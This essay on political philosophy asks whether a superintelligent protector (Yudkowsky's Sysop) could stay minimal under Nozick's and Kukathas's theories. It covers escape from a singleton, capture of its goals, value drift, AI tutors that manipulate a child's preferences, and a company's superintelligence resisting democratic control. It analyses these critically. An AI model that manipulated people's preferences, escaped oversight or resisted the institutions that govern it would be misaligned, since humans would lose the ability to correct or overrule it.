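A brief effect can also stop someone from leaving if it leads her to sign a contract. Suppose a persuasive AI talks to Ruth's daughter on her eighteenth birthday, and that evening she signs a contract to stay for fifty years. By the following spring most of the effect may be gone, but the contract would still bind her. Anyone who wants a superintelligent protector to enforce promises to stay should at least want a long cooling-off period.

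### The daughter who never doubts

Suppose instead that nobody has to persuade her of anything at eighteen, because she has grown up with an AI tutor that the town's elders told to raise a happy member of the community. The tutor never lies to her. She loves maps at six, so it sets her to surveying the valley. When she asks about the market town at eleven, it chooses when to answer and which examples to use so that she ends the lesson glad to live where she does. At eighteen she has an open gate, a share of her own and an invitation from Mei. She could pass an exam on all three societies, and she stays and is happy.

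Under the framework argument, this is a complete success. She belongs to a community that she wouldn't swap for any other. As with the brainwashed town, it doesn't matter how she came to feel this way. Bader accepts that people would very probably rather live in a world where nobody brainwashes them. But that doesn't mean they would rather belong to a different community, which is the only preference that counts. Alexander's compulsory class about other communities wouldn't change anything, because she already knows what it teaches.

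Nozick's ban on knowingly raising people to want to stay applied only to imaginary worlds, and it is hard to see how to extend it to real communities once tutors can predict how a child will turn out. Ordinary parents have only a rough idea of this, so the ban would allow most of what they do. A tutor that could predict the result of every lesson would be knowingly choosing what the child will want, even when it gave lessons that would lead her to leave.

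Someone could object that parents have always shaped their children and that this tutor is just better at it. The objection has some force, since it's hard to explain to the daughter why she should have had a clumsier upbringing and a less happy life. Telling her how the tutor worked and asking whether she minds doesn't settle it either, because a good enough tutor would have prepared her for that conversation too.

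But Ruth's daughter differs from the child of ordinary parents, because ordinary upbringing often fails. Some children of strict communities leave, and they are more likely to leave if the community suits them badly, so when most of them stay, that is some evidence in the community's favor. If Ruth's daughter had been restless, the tutor would have changed its lessons until she wasn't. She would have stayed whether or not the town was good for her, so her staying is no evidence that it is.

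This undermines Nozick's claim that people will find better ways to live by abandoning worse ones. For example, two towns might each start with 1,000 people, have just enough births to replace the people who die, and receive no newcomers. In the first town, children grow up in the usual way and a fifth of each generation leaves. The second town has the tutor, and only one person in a hundred leaves each generation. After five generations, the first town has about 330 people and the second about 950. Nozick's filter would make the second town look much better, although the difference in population may come entirely from the tutor.

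This problem can arise even if the elders sincerely believe that life in the town is the best there is and want the girl to have it. Kukathas would probably have to let them continue, because he wouldn't let an outside authority decide which upbringings are acceptable. The tutor has shaped the girl's conscience so well that she will never act against it.

### Nobody can leave the protector

Even without such tutors, if people could move whenever they liked, Ruth's daughter would find the same protector in every town. If the protector is a singleton, it loses nothing by treating people badly, because nobody can take their work, taxes or talents out of its reach. Kukathas thought a person who leaves needs a wider society to go to, but that society would have the same ruler as the town she left.

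People who can't leave a state can still sometimes resist it. Grimmelmann observes that human beings have to carry out a government's threats, and that other people can bribe, persuade or distract them. A software owner doesn't need people to carry out threats. When the company behind the virtual world *Second Life* suspected a player of fraud in a land auction, it took his land by deleting his name from its records. But software has power over people only as long as they use it. The player could switch off his computer and live in a world that the company didn't control. A protector like Yudkowsky's Sysop would have a software owner's power over all the matter in the solar system, and nobody could escape it by switching it off.

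Users of shared software can sometimes leave in another way, by copying the system and running it under different rules. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and diverted tens of millions of dollars. Most users switched to a version of the network's records that undid the transfer, and a minority who thought this was wrong carried on with the original. This works for records because they are easy to copy and copying them takes nothing away from anyone. Land can't be copied, so this doesn't help two groups who want different protectors for the same valley.

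Leaving the protector would therefore mean going somewhere it doesn't reach, such as a distant star. A protector could allow that, and a few thousand people who hated living under any superintelligence might accept a slow ship and a one-way trip. But such a settlement could produce the aggressor or the evil polis that Yudkowsky feared. If he was right, the protector has the same reason to stop the ship as it had to take charge. By stopping it, the protector would be running what Nozick called an east-berlin, however pleasant life was inside. It could offer to let the travelers go if they took a copy of it with them, but they would still be living under the protector.

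## Whether a superintelligent protector can stay minimal

If nobody can leave the protector, it matters a lot whether it only keeps the peace, as Nozick wanted his minimal state to do. The first part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes how such a state could grow out of a society with no government, and it also contains several reasons to expect the state to stay small.

### From neighborhood defense to a minimal state

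Like Locke, Nozick began with people who have rights but no government. Anyone may defend themselves, take compensation from somebody who has wronged them and punish the culprit. But people who judge their own quarrels exaggerate the harm and punish too harshly, so the other side retaliates. Even if Carlo promises to end a feud with Ruth, she can't be sure that he no longer feels entitled to revenge.

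People therefore band together to defend one another. Then everyone is always on call, and a paranoid member can drag the others into his disputes. If a group ignores quarrels among its own members, it may split into factions, and aggressors will join as many groups as they can to escape punishment. So the groups work out procedures for deciding who is right. Eventually they hire specialists, and companies start selling protection.

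Suppose two companies disagree about who wronged whom. If one keeps winning the resulting fights, its rival's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own headquarters, each keeps its own territory. If they are evenly matched, they may agree to obey a common judge to avoid the expense of constant fighting. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system.

Nozick thought that protection differs from most goods, such as cars, because its value depends on how it compares with what others have. Second-rate protection may be worth very little if your neighbor has the best. Each client who moves to a stronger protection company makes the weaker one less useful to those who stay.

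The dominant company isn't yet a state, because it protects only its clients, and other people can still enforce their own rights. Nozick argued that it may stop them because, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, private enforcement exposes everyone nearby to a serious risk of open conflict and to the fear of it. But the company has to compensate the people it restrains, and the simplest way to do that is to protect them too.

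In Nozick's terms, an *ultraminimal state* has a monopoly on force but protects only those who pay. Once it protects everyone, it is a minimal state. Paying clients then cover part of the cost of protecting others, which looks like redistribution. Nozick answered that the clients are compensating those people for a restriction placed on them, which is no more redistributive than returning stolen money.

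In Nozick's account, a state arises without anyone setting out to create one. He compared this to the origin of money. People who barter start to accept whichever goods are easiest to exchange for other things, and eventually they all use the same goods without having agreed to.

### Could a superintelligence arise this way?

People might well hire one. Companies could sell AI systems that guard homes and computers, and unhappy clients could cancel.

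One system might also dominate, probably faster than one of Nozick's protection companies would, because distance would protect a weaker AI less than it protects a weaker army. Evenly matched AIs might agree on a common judge, and if they all enforced its rulings, they would together form a singleton.

After that, the comparison starts to break down. Nozick's dominant company depends on its clients' fees and employs people as guards. He asked what would restrain an "outlaw" company that attacked innocent people. Its competitors could unite against it, and people could refuse to deal with its clients, although he thought such a boycott would work only on very optimistic assumptions. He also expected open robbers to have a harder time than states, because citizens often believe they have a duty to pay taxes and fight in their country's wars but feel no such duty to robbers.

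A superintelligence with its own power plants and robots wouldn't need fees, guards or anyone's sense of duty. It could start out as an ordinary business and later be free of all the constraints that had kept it honest.

The ban on private enforcement could also reach much further. Nozick's company forbids methods of justice that are too risky for other people. Suppose the judges in Mei's town convict an innocent person in one case out of a hundred, and the superintelligence does so in one case out of a million. The judges look reckless by comparison. Unless somebody sets the acceptable risk at a level humans can meet, the argument against vigilantes would also justify closing every human court. It would also justify stopping anyone from building a rival AI, since a bad one would be far more dangerous than a vigilante.

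In Nozick's story, the company then owes compensation. A superintelligence could easily protect everybody, but that might not be enough. If Mei's town wanted its own AI partly to defend itself against the superintelligence, being protected by it would not be a substitute.

A company could also skip the process Nozick describes by finishing the first superintelligence and switching it on as the world's protector. Nozick told his story to show that a state can arise without violating anyone's rights, because people are entitled to take each step in it. His argument wouldn't cover this protector, because nobody would have hired it.

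Nozick thought we learn a lot from seeing how a state could have arisen, even if no state did arise that way. That is reasonable as a point about explanation, but it is hard to see how a history that never happened could give an actual protector its authority. Under Nozick's own theory of property, what people are entitled to depends on how they actually got it, not on how they could have got it. The builders could ask for everyone's consent afterwards, but consent means little when people can't refuse.

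### Few rules, little interference, little power

A protector could be minimal because it has few rules, because it rarely interferes with anyone or because it has little power. A village constable is minimal in all of these ways, which makes them easy to confuse, but they often come apart:

| Protector | Rules | Interference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village constable | Few | Rare | Little |
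| Elders of Ruth's town | Many | Constant | Great inside the valley, little outside it |
| Nozick's minimal state | Few | Some taxes, police and courts | Great, but it needs people's money and labor |
| Yudkowsky's Sysop | Few | Almost none that people would notice | Total |

Nozick mainly limited the rules a state may enforce. Late in his life he still held that a society may force people to comply with only one layer of ethics, a set of negative rights, which are rights that others not do certain things to you, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites his book *Invariances* (2001). He could say less about limiting the state's power because any state he had in mind would consist of people, who can quit, disobey or take bribes. A superintelligence could follow his rules exactly, disturb almost nobody and still have the power to do whatever it liked.

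A protector's power matters even when it goes unused. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a slave with a kind master isn't free, even if the master never gives an order, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill. Ruth would be in a similar position. Her town would keep its day of rest only as long as the protector allowed it, and she might start being careful about what she said.

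Someone could reply that power is harmless if its holder will certainly never use it, just as a boulder is harmless if it will certainly never fall. I agree about the boulder, but we are rarely that certain about masters, who can change their minds or leave their slaves to a cruel son. Accepting a superintelligent protector would mean being extremely confident about how it will behave for as long as it lasts.

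### One rule and a lot of watching

Suppose the protector enforces only one rule, that nobody may kill anyone else. Oskar, who lives in Mei's town, is growing a deadly virus in his cellar.

Human police mostly act after a crime and rely on punishment to deter the next one. That works badly if one crime can kill millions and the killer doesn't mind dying. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that new technology may make such weapons cheap enough for ordinary people, and Goldstein and Salib take the possibility seriously in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). If it happens, the protector has to find anyone building such a weapon before they finish it.

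Oskar has bought some glassware and nutrient broth, read a few published papers and run some calculations. Brewers and biology teachers do the same, so the protector can recognize his plan only by putting these facts together. Since it doesn't know in advance that he is the culprit, it has to do the same for everyone. It can't make an exception for a town like Ruth's that wants no contact with machines, because an exempt town would be the best place to hide a laboratory.

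Suppose one person in 100 million would try something like this. In a population of 8 billion, that is 80 people. A test that catches all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag 8 million innocent people. The protector could search 8 million homes, or it could watch everyone more closely to make fewer mistakes. To get down to about 80 false alarms, it would have to wrongly flag only one innocent person in 100 million.

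A protector that knows more has to interfere less. The Sysop could leave people almost entirely alone because it would know nearly everything they were doing.

The protector could stop Oskar less intrusively by controlling equipment instead of people, for example by making sure that no machine will assemble a dangerous stretch of DNA. It could then ignore his opinions and love affairs. It could also delete any data it didn't need, and many people would mind being watched by a machine less than by a policeman. These are improvements, but the protector would still have to know what every laboratory was making, and anyone who gained control of it could tell it to stop deleting data.

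In a footnote, Nozick reprinted the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon's long complaint about government, which begins with being "watched, inspected, spied upon". A superintelligent protector could get rid of nearly everything else on Proudhon's list, including taxes and prisons, while still keeping people under surveillance.

Whether the protector may watch everyone also depends on how it treats rights. Nozick distinguished between minimizing violations of rights, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", and treating rights as *side constraints*, or limits on what you yourself may do. Suppose a sheriff could calm a murderous mob by punishing a man he knows is innocent. He should do it if his goal is to minimize violations, but side constraints forbid it.

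A protector that minimized rights violations could justify searching, detaining or drugging people whenever that prevented more violations than it caused. Nozick's state has to respect side constraints, which is much safer, but they don't clearly forbid surveillance. The protector might have no right to enter Oskar's cellar, yet it could measure the heat coming through the wall. Nozick also hoped largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints may be violated to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". A protector responsible for stopping people like Oskar would face that question regularly.

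### Deciding what counts as consent and who counts as a person

Even a small set of rules can require a lot of judgment. Suppose a stranger buys a hill from Ruth's town at a good price and doesn't mention that he plans to build a casino on it. The town wouldn't have sold if it had known. Nozick thought a buyer like this uses the seller merely as a means, even if he pays well. He asked whether people have to reveal such plans, and concluded that the question was interesting for moral philosophy but not for political philosophy.

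A protector that enforces contracts and prohibits fraud can't easily avoid deciding whether silence counts as fraud. If it does, the protector has to police what people leave out of every negotiation. If it doesn't, the protector has to make the town hand over the hill. Courts in different countries can now give different answers and revise them as cases come up, but a single protector's answer would apply everywhere.

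Deciding who has rights is harder still. Suppose that Anton, the glassblower, has a program on his computer that talks like a person and begs him to let it out. If it is a person, Anton is imprisoning it and the protector should free it. If it is a character in a game, the protector would be breaking into his computer and destroying his property. A rule against force doesn't help, because the disagreement is about whether the program is a person who can be a victim of force.

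Yudkowsky's Sysop would have to work out which programs can suffer before it could protect them. It would also need a view on animals and embryos, which communities already disagree about bitterly. Kukathas thought that a state can't enforce an idea of justice without taking a side. Even a protector whose only rule was against killing would have to take a side on all of these questions.

### The case for power that stays in the background

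Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an all-powerful machine need not meddle. He went further in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), where he hoped for a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when people no longer needed it. He called himself strongly individualistic and wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

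The comparison with laws of nature is a good one. Gravity constrains everyone all the time, but nobody feels oppressed by it, partly because it doesn't single anyone out. Yudkowsky added that people already live under natural laws that make them age and die, so he didn't see why living under kinder ones would be like living under a tyrant.

But people can also plan around gravity because it never changes. Yudkowsky refused to fix the protector's rules in advance, and he said he wasn't even allowed to program this picture of a fading superintelligence into it. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want, which might be something more intrusive.

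It is also unclear how the superintelligence could vanish. Yudkowsky wanted a protector to stop aggressors and to rescue people whom nobody else could reach, and both dangers would return when it left. It could first change the world so that nobody could build a weapon or a torture chamber, but its power would then remain as rules that nobody could repeal.

Yudkowsky wrote the post during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson replied that many people would see an attempt to put the world under such an AI as an act of war against them, however good its values were. Yudkowsky answered that someone who voluntarily splits a pie into three shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who takes it all. That's true and a fair defense of the person's motives, but the other two still have to trust him while he divides the pie, and Hanson's point was that they might not want to.

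### Politics, capture and decay

Hanson worried about how other people would react to the builders. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, doubted that well-meaning builders would be in charge at all. Yudkowsky, who worked at SIAI (the Singularity Institute), had expected any regulations from Congress to be unworkable. He also thought regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make AI friendly.

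Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, not five thousand, and that the owners of those computers would choose the AIs' values, rather than the researchers. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. Researchers who had a breakthrough would publish or sell it, or a government might seize it, as governments did with cryptography research in the 1970s.

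He also objected that the design left the programmers or the AI to define words like "good" and "mistaken". The AI's owners could then define them however they liked. The same would be true of "force" and "consent", so a company could build a protector with exactly Nozick's rules and still decide most disputes in its own favor.

Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, with an agency to monitor its development. He was right that the leading AI systems would belong to organizations able to spend billions of dollars on computers. His proposal is less convincing, because he himself says governments want power, and a government that monitors every AI project is in a good position to take one over. He relied on voters to prevent this.

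Kukathas would probably doubt that a superintelligent protector could stay minimal, since he expected powerful groups to gain control of any court with final authority. A superintelligence might be easier to capture than a court. It takes years to fill a court with judges chosen for their loyalty, and some of them turn out not to be loyal. Someone who could secretly change a superintelligence's goals before it started work would have to succeed only once.

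One of Kukathas's reasons for distrusting states may not apply to a superintelligent protector. He thought a state always has interests of its own, but an AI needn't want a bigger budget or a longer career. He also objected to unchecked power itself, however, so a short list of rules wouldn't satisfy him.

In December 2023 Palladium, a magazine about politics and technology, published an essay arguing that no singleton can last. Any large agent has to divide up its work. A protector might need one part to look for weapons, another to settle disputes and another to run its power supply. Even if the parts shared the same ultimate values, they would compete for resources. An outside threat can make rival human factions cooperate, but a singleton faces none. The essay therefore predicts that the parts will compete and occasionally fight until the singleton has lost both its unity and its values.

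The essay adds that a ruler's concepts stop fitting the world as the ruler changes it. The idea of liberty was clear enough in eighteenth-century America but has since become much more ambiguous, partly because of its success. A rule against killing people could also become ambiguous once minds can copy themselves and merge.

Palladium also notes that researchers spent about twenty years looking for an AI design that would provably keep its goals and cooperate with its own copies. The essay suggests they failed because of mathematical limits such as Gödel's theorems, which restrict what a formal system can prove about itself. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a machine can behave consistently without proving that it will. Copies of a single program also might not have the different families and ambitions that help split human organizations.

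The essay could be wrong on some points and still matter, though. A protector would have to last for a very long time with nobody outside to repair it, so even a slow drift could be disastrous. By the time it went wrong, the communities would probably have given up their own defenses.

### One protector, several or an AI under democratic control

People could instead have several superintelligences that kept one another in check. Mei could then switch to a different one if hers treated her badly, and each would have a reason to expose the others' lies. However, Yudkowsky's two reasons for a single protector would still apply, and so would Nozick's story, in which rival protectors tend either to fight until one wins, to divide up the territory or to agree on a common judge. If the superintelligences agreed with one another but not with the people they protected, those people would in effect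 have one protector again.

Another option is to keep AI under institutions that people control. Goldstein and Salib defend a future of markets and democratic government, even after humanity has spread across many planets. In one version, the planets belong to a federation with many levels, and broader levels have weaker rules. Some planets would govern themselves with little outside involvement. This looks a lot like a framework for utopia, although they cite neither Nozick nor Kukathas. Unlike Nozick, they want democratic government to provide public goods and redistribute wealth.

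Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that democracies can correct mistakes. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in the far future, when people will know less about which policies work and a bad ruler might live for thousands of years. They would let an AI propose policies and argue for them in public, but give it no special power to enact them. They also reject planning on "the assumption of a perfect AI overlord."

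Giving AIs the vote could undermine elections, since someone could make a million AI voters who all agreed with them. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying a vote to AIs that only do what a particular person wants, capping the total share of AI votes, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. They would put many of these rules in a constitution so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them. Somebody would still have to judge which AIs have goals of their own, which is nearly as hard as Anton's case.

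A more serious problem is that the institutions may be unable to enforce their decisions. Goldstein and Salib say that if one private company owned all the AI workers, a democracy could easily take its property or regulate it heavily. That's plausible while the state's police and army are stronger than the company, but much less so if the company has a superintelligence willing to resist.

They could reply that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, rights and separate branches of government exist partly to prevent it. But past institutions all depended on large numbers of people who could strike or desert. They also doubt that groups with different values would ever agree to hand power to one institution. That is a good objection to relying on agreement, but a company that was winning a race might not seek other groups' agreement.

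Democratic control would also be too slow to stop Oskar, since the virus would spread before people could vote on a response. Voters could set the protector's rules in advance and review its actions afterwards, much as they do with a fire service. This works as long as voters can still overrule the protector.

| | One protector | Several rivals | AI under democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops an aggressor | The protector | The other protectors, if they unite in time | The AI, under rules that voters set |
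| What stops a protector from going bad | Its own values | The other protectors | Elections, courts and the ability to shut it down |
| Most likely failure | Its values are wrong or drift, and nobody can fix them | War, or a merger into one protector | The AI or its owner ignores the institutions |
| How it could be minimal | Few rules, little interference | Limited power while the balance lasts | Limited power while people can overrule it |

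## Whether communities can be kept from affecting one another

A protector has less to decide when communities have little effect on one another. In Nozick's model of imagined worlds, one world can affect another only by attracting its members. Real communities share air, rivers and roads. They can harm one another physically, lose members to one another, and pick up one another's ideas. Physical harm is the easiest of these effects for a protector to deal with.

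### When one person may cross another's boundary

Nozick pictured each person's rights as a line around them. Breaking someone's arm crosses the line, and so does dumping soot on their house. He asked why we shouldn't allow every crossing as long as the person responsible pays the victim enough to leave them no worse off than if it had never happened.

One reason is fear. Suppose a man tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that if he does he will pay you $2,000, enough to make up for the injury. You would still spend the month afraid, and so would everyone else he might choose. He pays only the people he hurts, so the others get nothing for their fear. Not every threat is this frightening. If someone might take your car next month and would pay for all the inconvenience, you probably wouldn't be afraid.

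Another reason is that paying a victim just enough to break even gives the whole gain from the crossing to the person who did it, whereas people who make a deal in advance usually share the gain. Some injuries also can't be compensated, and some offenders can't pay.

Conversely, Nozick asked why we shouldn't forbid every crossing that the victim hasn't agreed to. People cause accidents even with the best of intentions, so under that rule anybody could be punished for one. Asking first can also be impossible or very expensive, because nobody knows who the victim will be or because the victim can't be reached. Nozick's rough answer was that an act may go ahead without permission, with payment afterwards, if people don't fear it, asking first would cost too much, and its benefits are great enough. He admitted that he had no precise principle for combining these conditions.

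Nozick's reasoning depends heavily on how hard it is to ask people for permission. A superintelligence could contact everyone affected within a second, so by that reasoning many more acts would need permission in advance, and many more people could refuse it.

Risk is harder to handle because every furnace and truck carries a small chance of killing a neighbor, and Nozick couldn't say how small that chance has to be before it stops violating the neighbor's rights. Running trains may expose passers-by to the same risk as forcing them to play Russian roulette with a gun that has very many chambers. People allow trains because they value them, but then somebody has to judge which risky activities are valuable enough to allow.

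Nozick held that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they restrict. If they forbid a man with epilepsy to drive in a society where almost everyone drives, they should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on them. If a protector closed one commune's laboratory as too dangerous but let every other town keep its own, it would face the question of whether the commune was owed compensation.

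### A glassworks upwind of an orchard

Nozick thought a society should allow pollution when the people who benefit could compensate everyone it harms and still be better off, and that they should then pay that compensation. An airport, for example, might soundproof nearby houses and pay the owners for any remaining loss in value.

Suppose Mei's town plans a glassworks with the same stakes as its dam. It would earn the town 100 a year, and the smoke would cost Ruth's town 60 a year in spoiled fruit. The protector could do nothing, ban the glassworks, make Mei's town pay full compensation, or require Ruth's town to agree first:

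| Rule | Mei's town | Ruth's town | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | +100 | −60 | +40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full compensation of 60 | +40 | 0 | +40 |
| Bargaining, with a price of 80 | +20 | +20 | +40 |

The ban forgoes a gain of 40. Compensation and bargaining both let the glassworks run. Mei's town gets the whole 40 under compensation, but if the parties bargain, they can agree on any price between 60 and 100.

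Bargaining can also fail. If Ruth's town holds out for 95 and Mei's town won't go above 65, there is no glassworks, and the result is the same as a ban. Compensation avoids the standoff, but someone has to put a value on the smoke damage. Suppose the founders of Ruth's town planted the orchard, and the townspeople would need 120 to feel no worse off, but the fruit would sell for only 60. If the protector orders a payment of 60, Mei's town gains 40 and Ruth's town loses 60, so the glassworks does more harm than good. If Ruth's town may refuse, it turns down anything below 120, and Mei's town drops the plan.

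Nozick thought negotiation was the best way to find the right price. A superintelligence might guess it accurately, but it would have to know the people of Ruth's town very well. If it asked them, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

Ruth's town may also be able to reduce the damage. Suppose covers for the trees cost 20 and cut the loss from spoiled fruit from 60 to 15, so the smoke costs the town 35 in all. Nozick would base compensation on what a reasonably prudent victim would lose, so Mei's town would pay 35 whether or not anyone put up the covers. If nobody did, Ruth's town would bear the remaining 25 of its 60 loss.

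Suppose that Mei's town has the right to make smoke but doesn't want a glassworks. It could announce one anyway and take 50 from Ruth's town for dropping the plan. Nozick called this kind of exchange unproductive, because Ruth's town would be no worse off if nobody could make such deals. He compared it to blackmail, and would let the seller charge only for what it gives up by holding back, which here is nothing. To apply this rule, the protector would have to find out whether Mei's town ever meant to build the glassworks, which it couldn't learn by monitoring smoke.

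If the smoke spreads over 600 villages and costs each 0.1, the total is still 60, but no village would find it worthwhile to sue. Nozick imagined a polluter who costs every American 20 cents, which in 1974 came to over $40 million. He suggested that law firms could act as "public's agents", suing on behalf of everyone affected and passing the money on to them. Software like Krier's bargaining agents could do this for almost nothing.

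A superintelligent protector could deal with most physical harm by measuring smoke, water and germs, blocking the worst harms, and charging for the rest. It would have more trouble protecting things nobody owns. Nozick's discussion left out clear skies, and a community that put enough mirrors into orbit could spoil the night sky for everybody without touching anyone's property. Deaths are also hard to price, because the victim can't collect compensation. Nozick suggested that people could sell the right to that compensation while alive, but this wouldn't help with an act that might kill everyone.

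### Towns that don't affect one another

Tiebout's model of people choosing among towns leaves out spillovers altogether. He set it out in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), and it relies on these assumptions:

1. People can move freely and go to the town that suits them best.
2. They know what each town offers.
3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Nobody's job ties them to a place. Tiebout suggested imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
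5. No town's services help or harm people in other towns.
6. Each kind of town has a best size.
7. Towns below that size try to attract people, and towns above it try to keep them out.

In Tiebout's model, as Stoddard summarizes it in *Charles M. Tiebout, A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures, 1956*, towns fill up with people who value public services similarly, until nobody could do better by moving. This is close to Nozick's idea of a stable association.

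A 2006 book chapter, *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States*, compares Tiebout's result with the first welfare theorem, which holds that under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach a point where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A wasteful town loses residents much as a wasteful firm loses customers. The welfare theorem fails if buyers and sellers harm bystanders, and Tiebout's fifth assumption rules out the same problem among towns. He knew that public services can have side effects, and gave the example of a new housing project that also helps people who don't live in it by clearing away a slum.

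People who live on shares handed out by a superintelligence would be much like the people in Tiebout's model, who live on dividends. Even if no smoke crossed their borders, communities would still affect one another whenever people moved.

A hundred households might share a school and a clinic that cost 1,000 a year, or 10 each. If the twenty richest leave, the rest pay 12.50. If that drives out another twenty, the remaining sixty pay almost 17. Muldoon points out that the people with the most money and flexibility usually leave first, so those left behind may lose both the town they liked and the means to move elsewhere. He thinks this may be worse than always being outvoted, because a minority can at least appeal to the majority it lives with, while people left behind have no such claim on those who left.

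Overlapping communities can affect each other even if nobody moves. Members of a homeowners' association that has its own pool may vote against a public one because they don't want to pay twice. They are usually better organized than their neighbors, so they often win. Muldoon argues that some clubs go further and offer exclusion itself as a benefit. Such effects would matter in Kukathas's archipelago, where associations overlap.

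Nozick's rules give the protector no grounds to intervene in these cases. An act that reduces someone's well-being is a candidate for prohibition only if it also crosses a boundary of their rights, and nobody has a right to have their neighbors stay. The protector could easily count who leaves, but it could stop them only by taking away people's freedom to leave. It could charge them for leaving instead, but that has the same drawback as Alexander's tax on exploitative moves.

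Muldoon would rather help poorer people move, though he concedes that this could speed up a town's collapse. A superintelligence that ran schools and clinics for almost nothing would solve the money problem, but it couldn't make up for a congregation shrinking to six people.

Nozick did want a rule against buying all the land around a person so that he cannot leave without trespassing. He rejected the reply that the person should have bought a right of way beforehand, since enemies can always buy a wider ring of land, which raises the question "exit to where?" Nor did he think a theory of liberty should depend on having helicopters to lift people out. He relied on his proviso about property to forbid such a trap. A superintelligent protector could enforce this by keeping corridors open between all communities, though a town that wanted no visitors might object to a corridor at its gate.

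### Keeping out ideas

In *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall*, Robin Hanson (2020) asks readers to imagine living in the human quarter of a huge city full of aliens, as a way to think about dealings between communities that don't understand one another. The quarter is too small to supply itself, so its residents have to trade and work with aliens they can't simply trust.

Hanson divides the problems of any utopia into the same three parts. The *garden* is a community's internal life, which it mostly has to work out for itself. The *world* is the larger order that the community takes part in but can't control. The *wall* is how its members deal with outsiders. Hanson thinks utopias with very different gardens might want similar walls, because a few simple and cautious rules could work with almost anyone. His example is paying for results. Ruth's town could agree to pay a foreign engineer only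 if the bridge stands, without judging his methods or sharing his values.

This is a good design for trade, but trade also spreads ideas. The engineer may talk to the children while he builds the bridge, and people from the quarter who work for aliens come home every evening. Hanson mentions finding the right level of contact but doesn't say how a community would find it.

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, takes up Nozick's and Hanson's ideas and asks how open the walls should be once there is artificial general intelligence. The article uses two scales. *Cultural integrity* is how well communities keep their way of life as newcomers arrive and children grow up. *Membrane permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross between them. High and low values on each scale give four outcomes:

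| | Borders nearly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| **Ways of life last** | *Meta-dystopian enclosure*: every community is sealed and nobody can leave | *Meta-utopian uplift*: people and ideas move, while communities stay distinct and can improve |
| **Ways of life fade** | *Cultural collapse*: communities lose their identity, and nothing arrives from outside to restore it | *Monocultural takeover*: one culture spreads until it has replaced the rest |

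Ramsahoye also describes a mixed condition in which several cultures compete for supremacy. One culture could take over because an idea spreads like a virus, because one country uses its lead in AI to impose its culture, or because everybody willingly adopts the same ideal. Nozick could accept a single way of life that everyone had freely chosen, but Ramsahoye would still count it as a loss, because the world would miss out on ways of living that nobody had yet thought of.

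Ramsahoye illustrates this conceptual scheme with cases such as Tibet, whose mountains protected its culture, but gives no data on where any society falls on either scale. The scales may not be independent, since open borders help wear a culture down. Plotting a whole civilization as a single point also hides differences between its communities, such as when one town is nearly closed and a neighboring one is wide open.

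Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one section of Ramsahoye's article, describes what he calls the symmetry problem. A community that fears being absorbed can close its borders and filter what its members see, but these barriers also trap members who want to leave, suppress dissent and stop people from learning that they might be wrong. Opening the barriers helps those members but exposes the community to takeover again. A central authority might impose the barriers, or communities might adopt them one by one because those without them keep dissolving. Aggarwal thinks a good middle ground exists only if the defenses can be selective, and he calls it an open question whether they can.

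A superintelligent protector that blocked manipulation between communities but let honest argument through would be deciding what every community may hear. The two can be hard to tell apart. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI that beat the debaters did so mainly by making more factual claims, which looks a lot like argument.

The protector could let each adult choose a filter instead of letting the town choose for everyone, as Alexander's archipelago does. Ruth's grown daughter could then ask about the market town in private. That would help her a lot, but it would end a way of life that depends on nobody in town watching television. The protector could also keep broadcasts out and let people visit other towns and return. The visitors would bring back what they had seen, so the town would have to choose between hearing about the outside and refusing to let its people come home.

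Charging for ideas makes even less sense. If songs from Mei's town win over half the young people in Ruth's, Mei's town has crossed nobody's boundary, because the listeners chose to listen. Many imported ideas are also improvements, such as a better way to treat a fever. To set a price, the protector would have to know whether the young people had been corrupted or had learned something, and Ruth and her daughter disagree about that.

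### Whether distance would restore isolation

Communities around different stars might not need barriers to keep them from affecting one another. Ramsahoye expects the limit on the speed of travel and the expansion of the universe to keep them apart, as mountains and oceans once did. Different cultures would then survive without anyone protecting them, and local values would last for thousands of years.

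Distance between stars would make a war of conquest harder, but it would slow people much more than ideas. The star nearest to the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a radio message would take about 4.2 years to get there. A ship going a tenth as fast as light, far faster than any that people have built, would take 42. Someone might therefore hear about a place where she would be happier and be too old to enjoy it by the time she arrived.

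Distance would not stop every attack either. A projectile launched from 100 light-years away at 99 percent of the speed of light would arrive about a year after the first light from its launch. A protector would need a copy of itself near every star to react in time, and messages between the copies would take years. Without a copy nearby, it could do nothing about an evil polis like the one Yudkowsky feared.

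If minds could run on computers, people could travel as signals, as fast as any message. They would arrive only if someone received the signal and ran it, so a community could keep them out by switching off its receiver. Communities in very distant galaxies would eventually be completely isolated, because the expansion of the universe will carry them beyond the reach of even light sent from here. But then nobody could move to another galaxy or call one for help. Real distances can't provide both the isolation and the instant movement between worlds that Nozick imagined.

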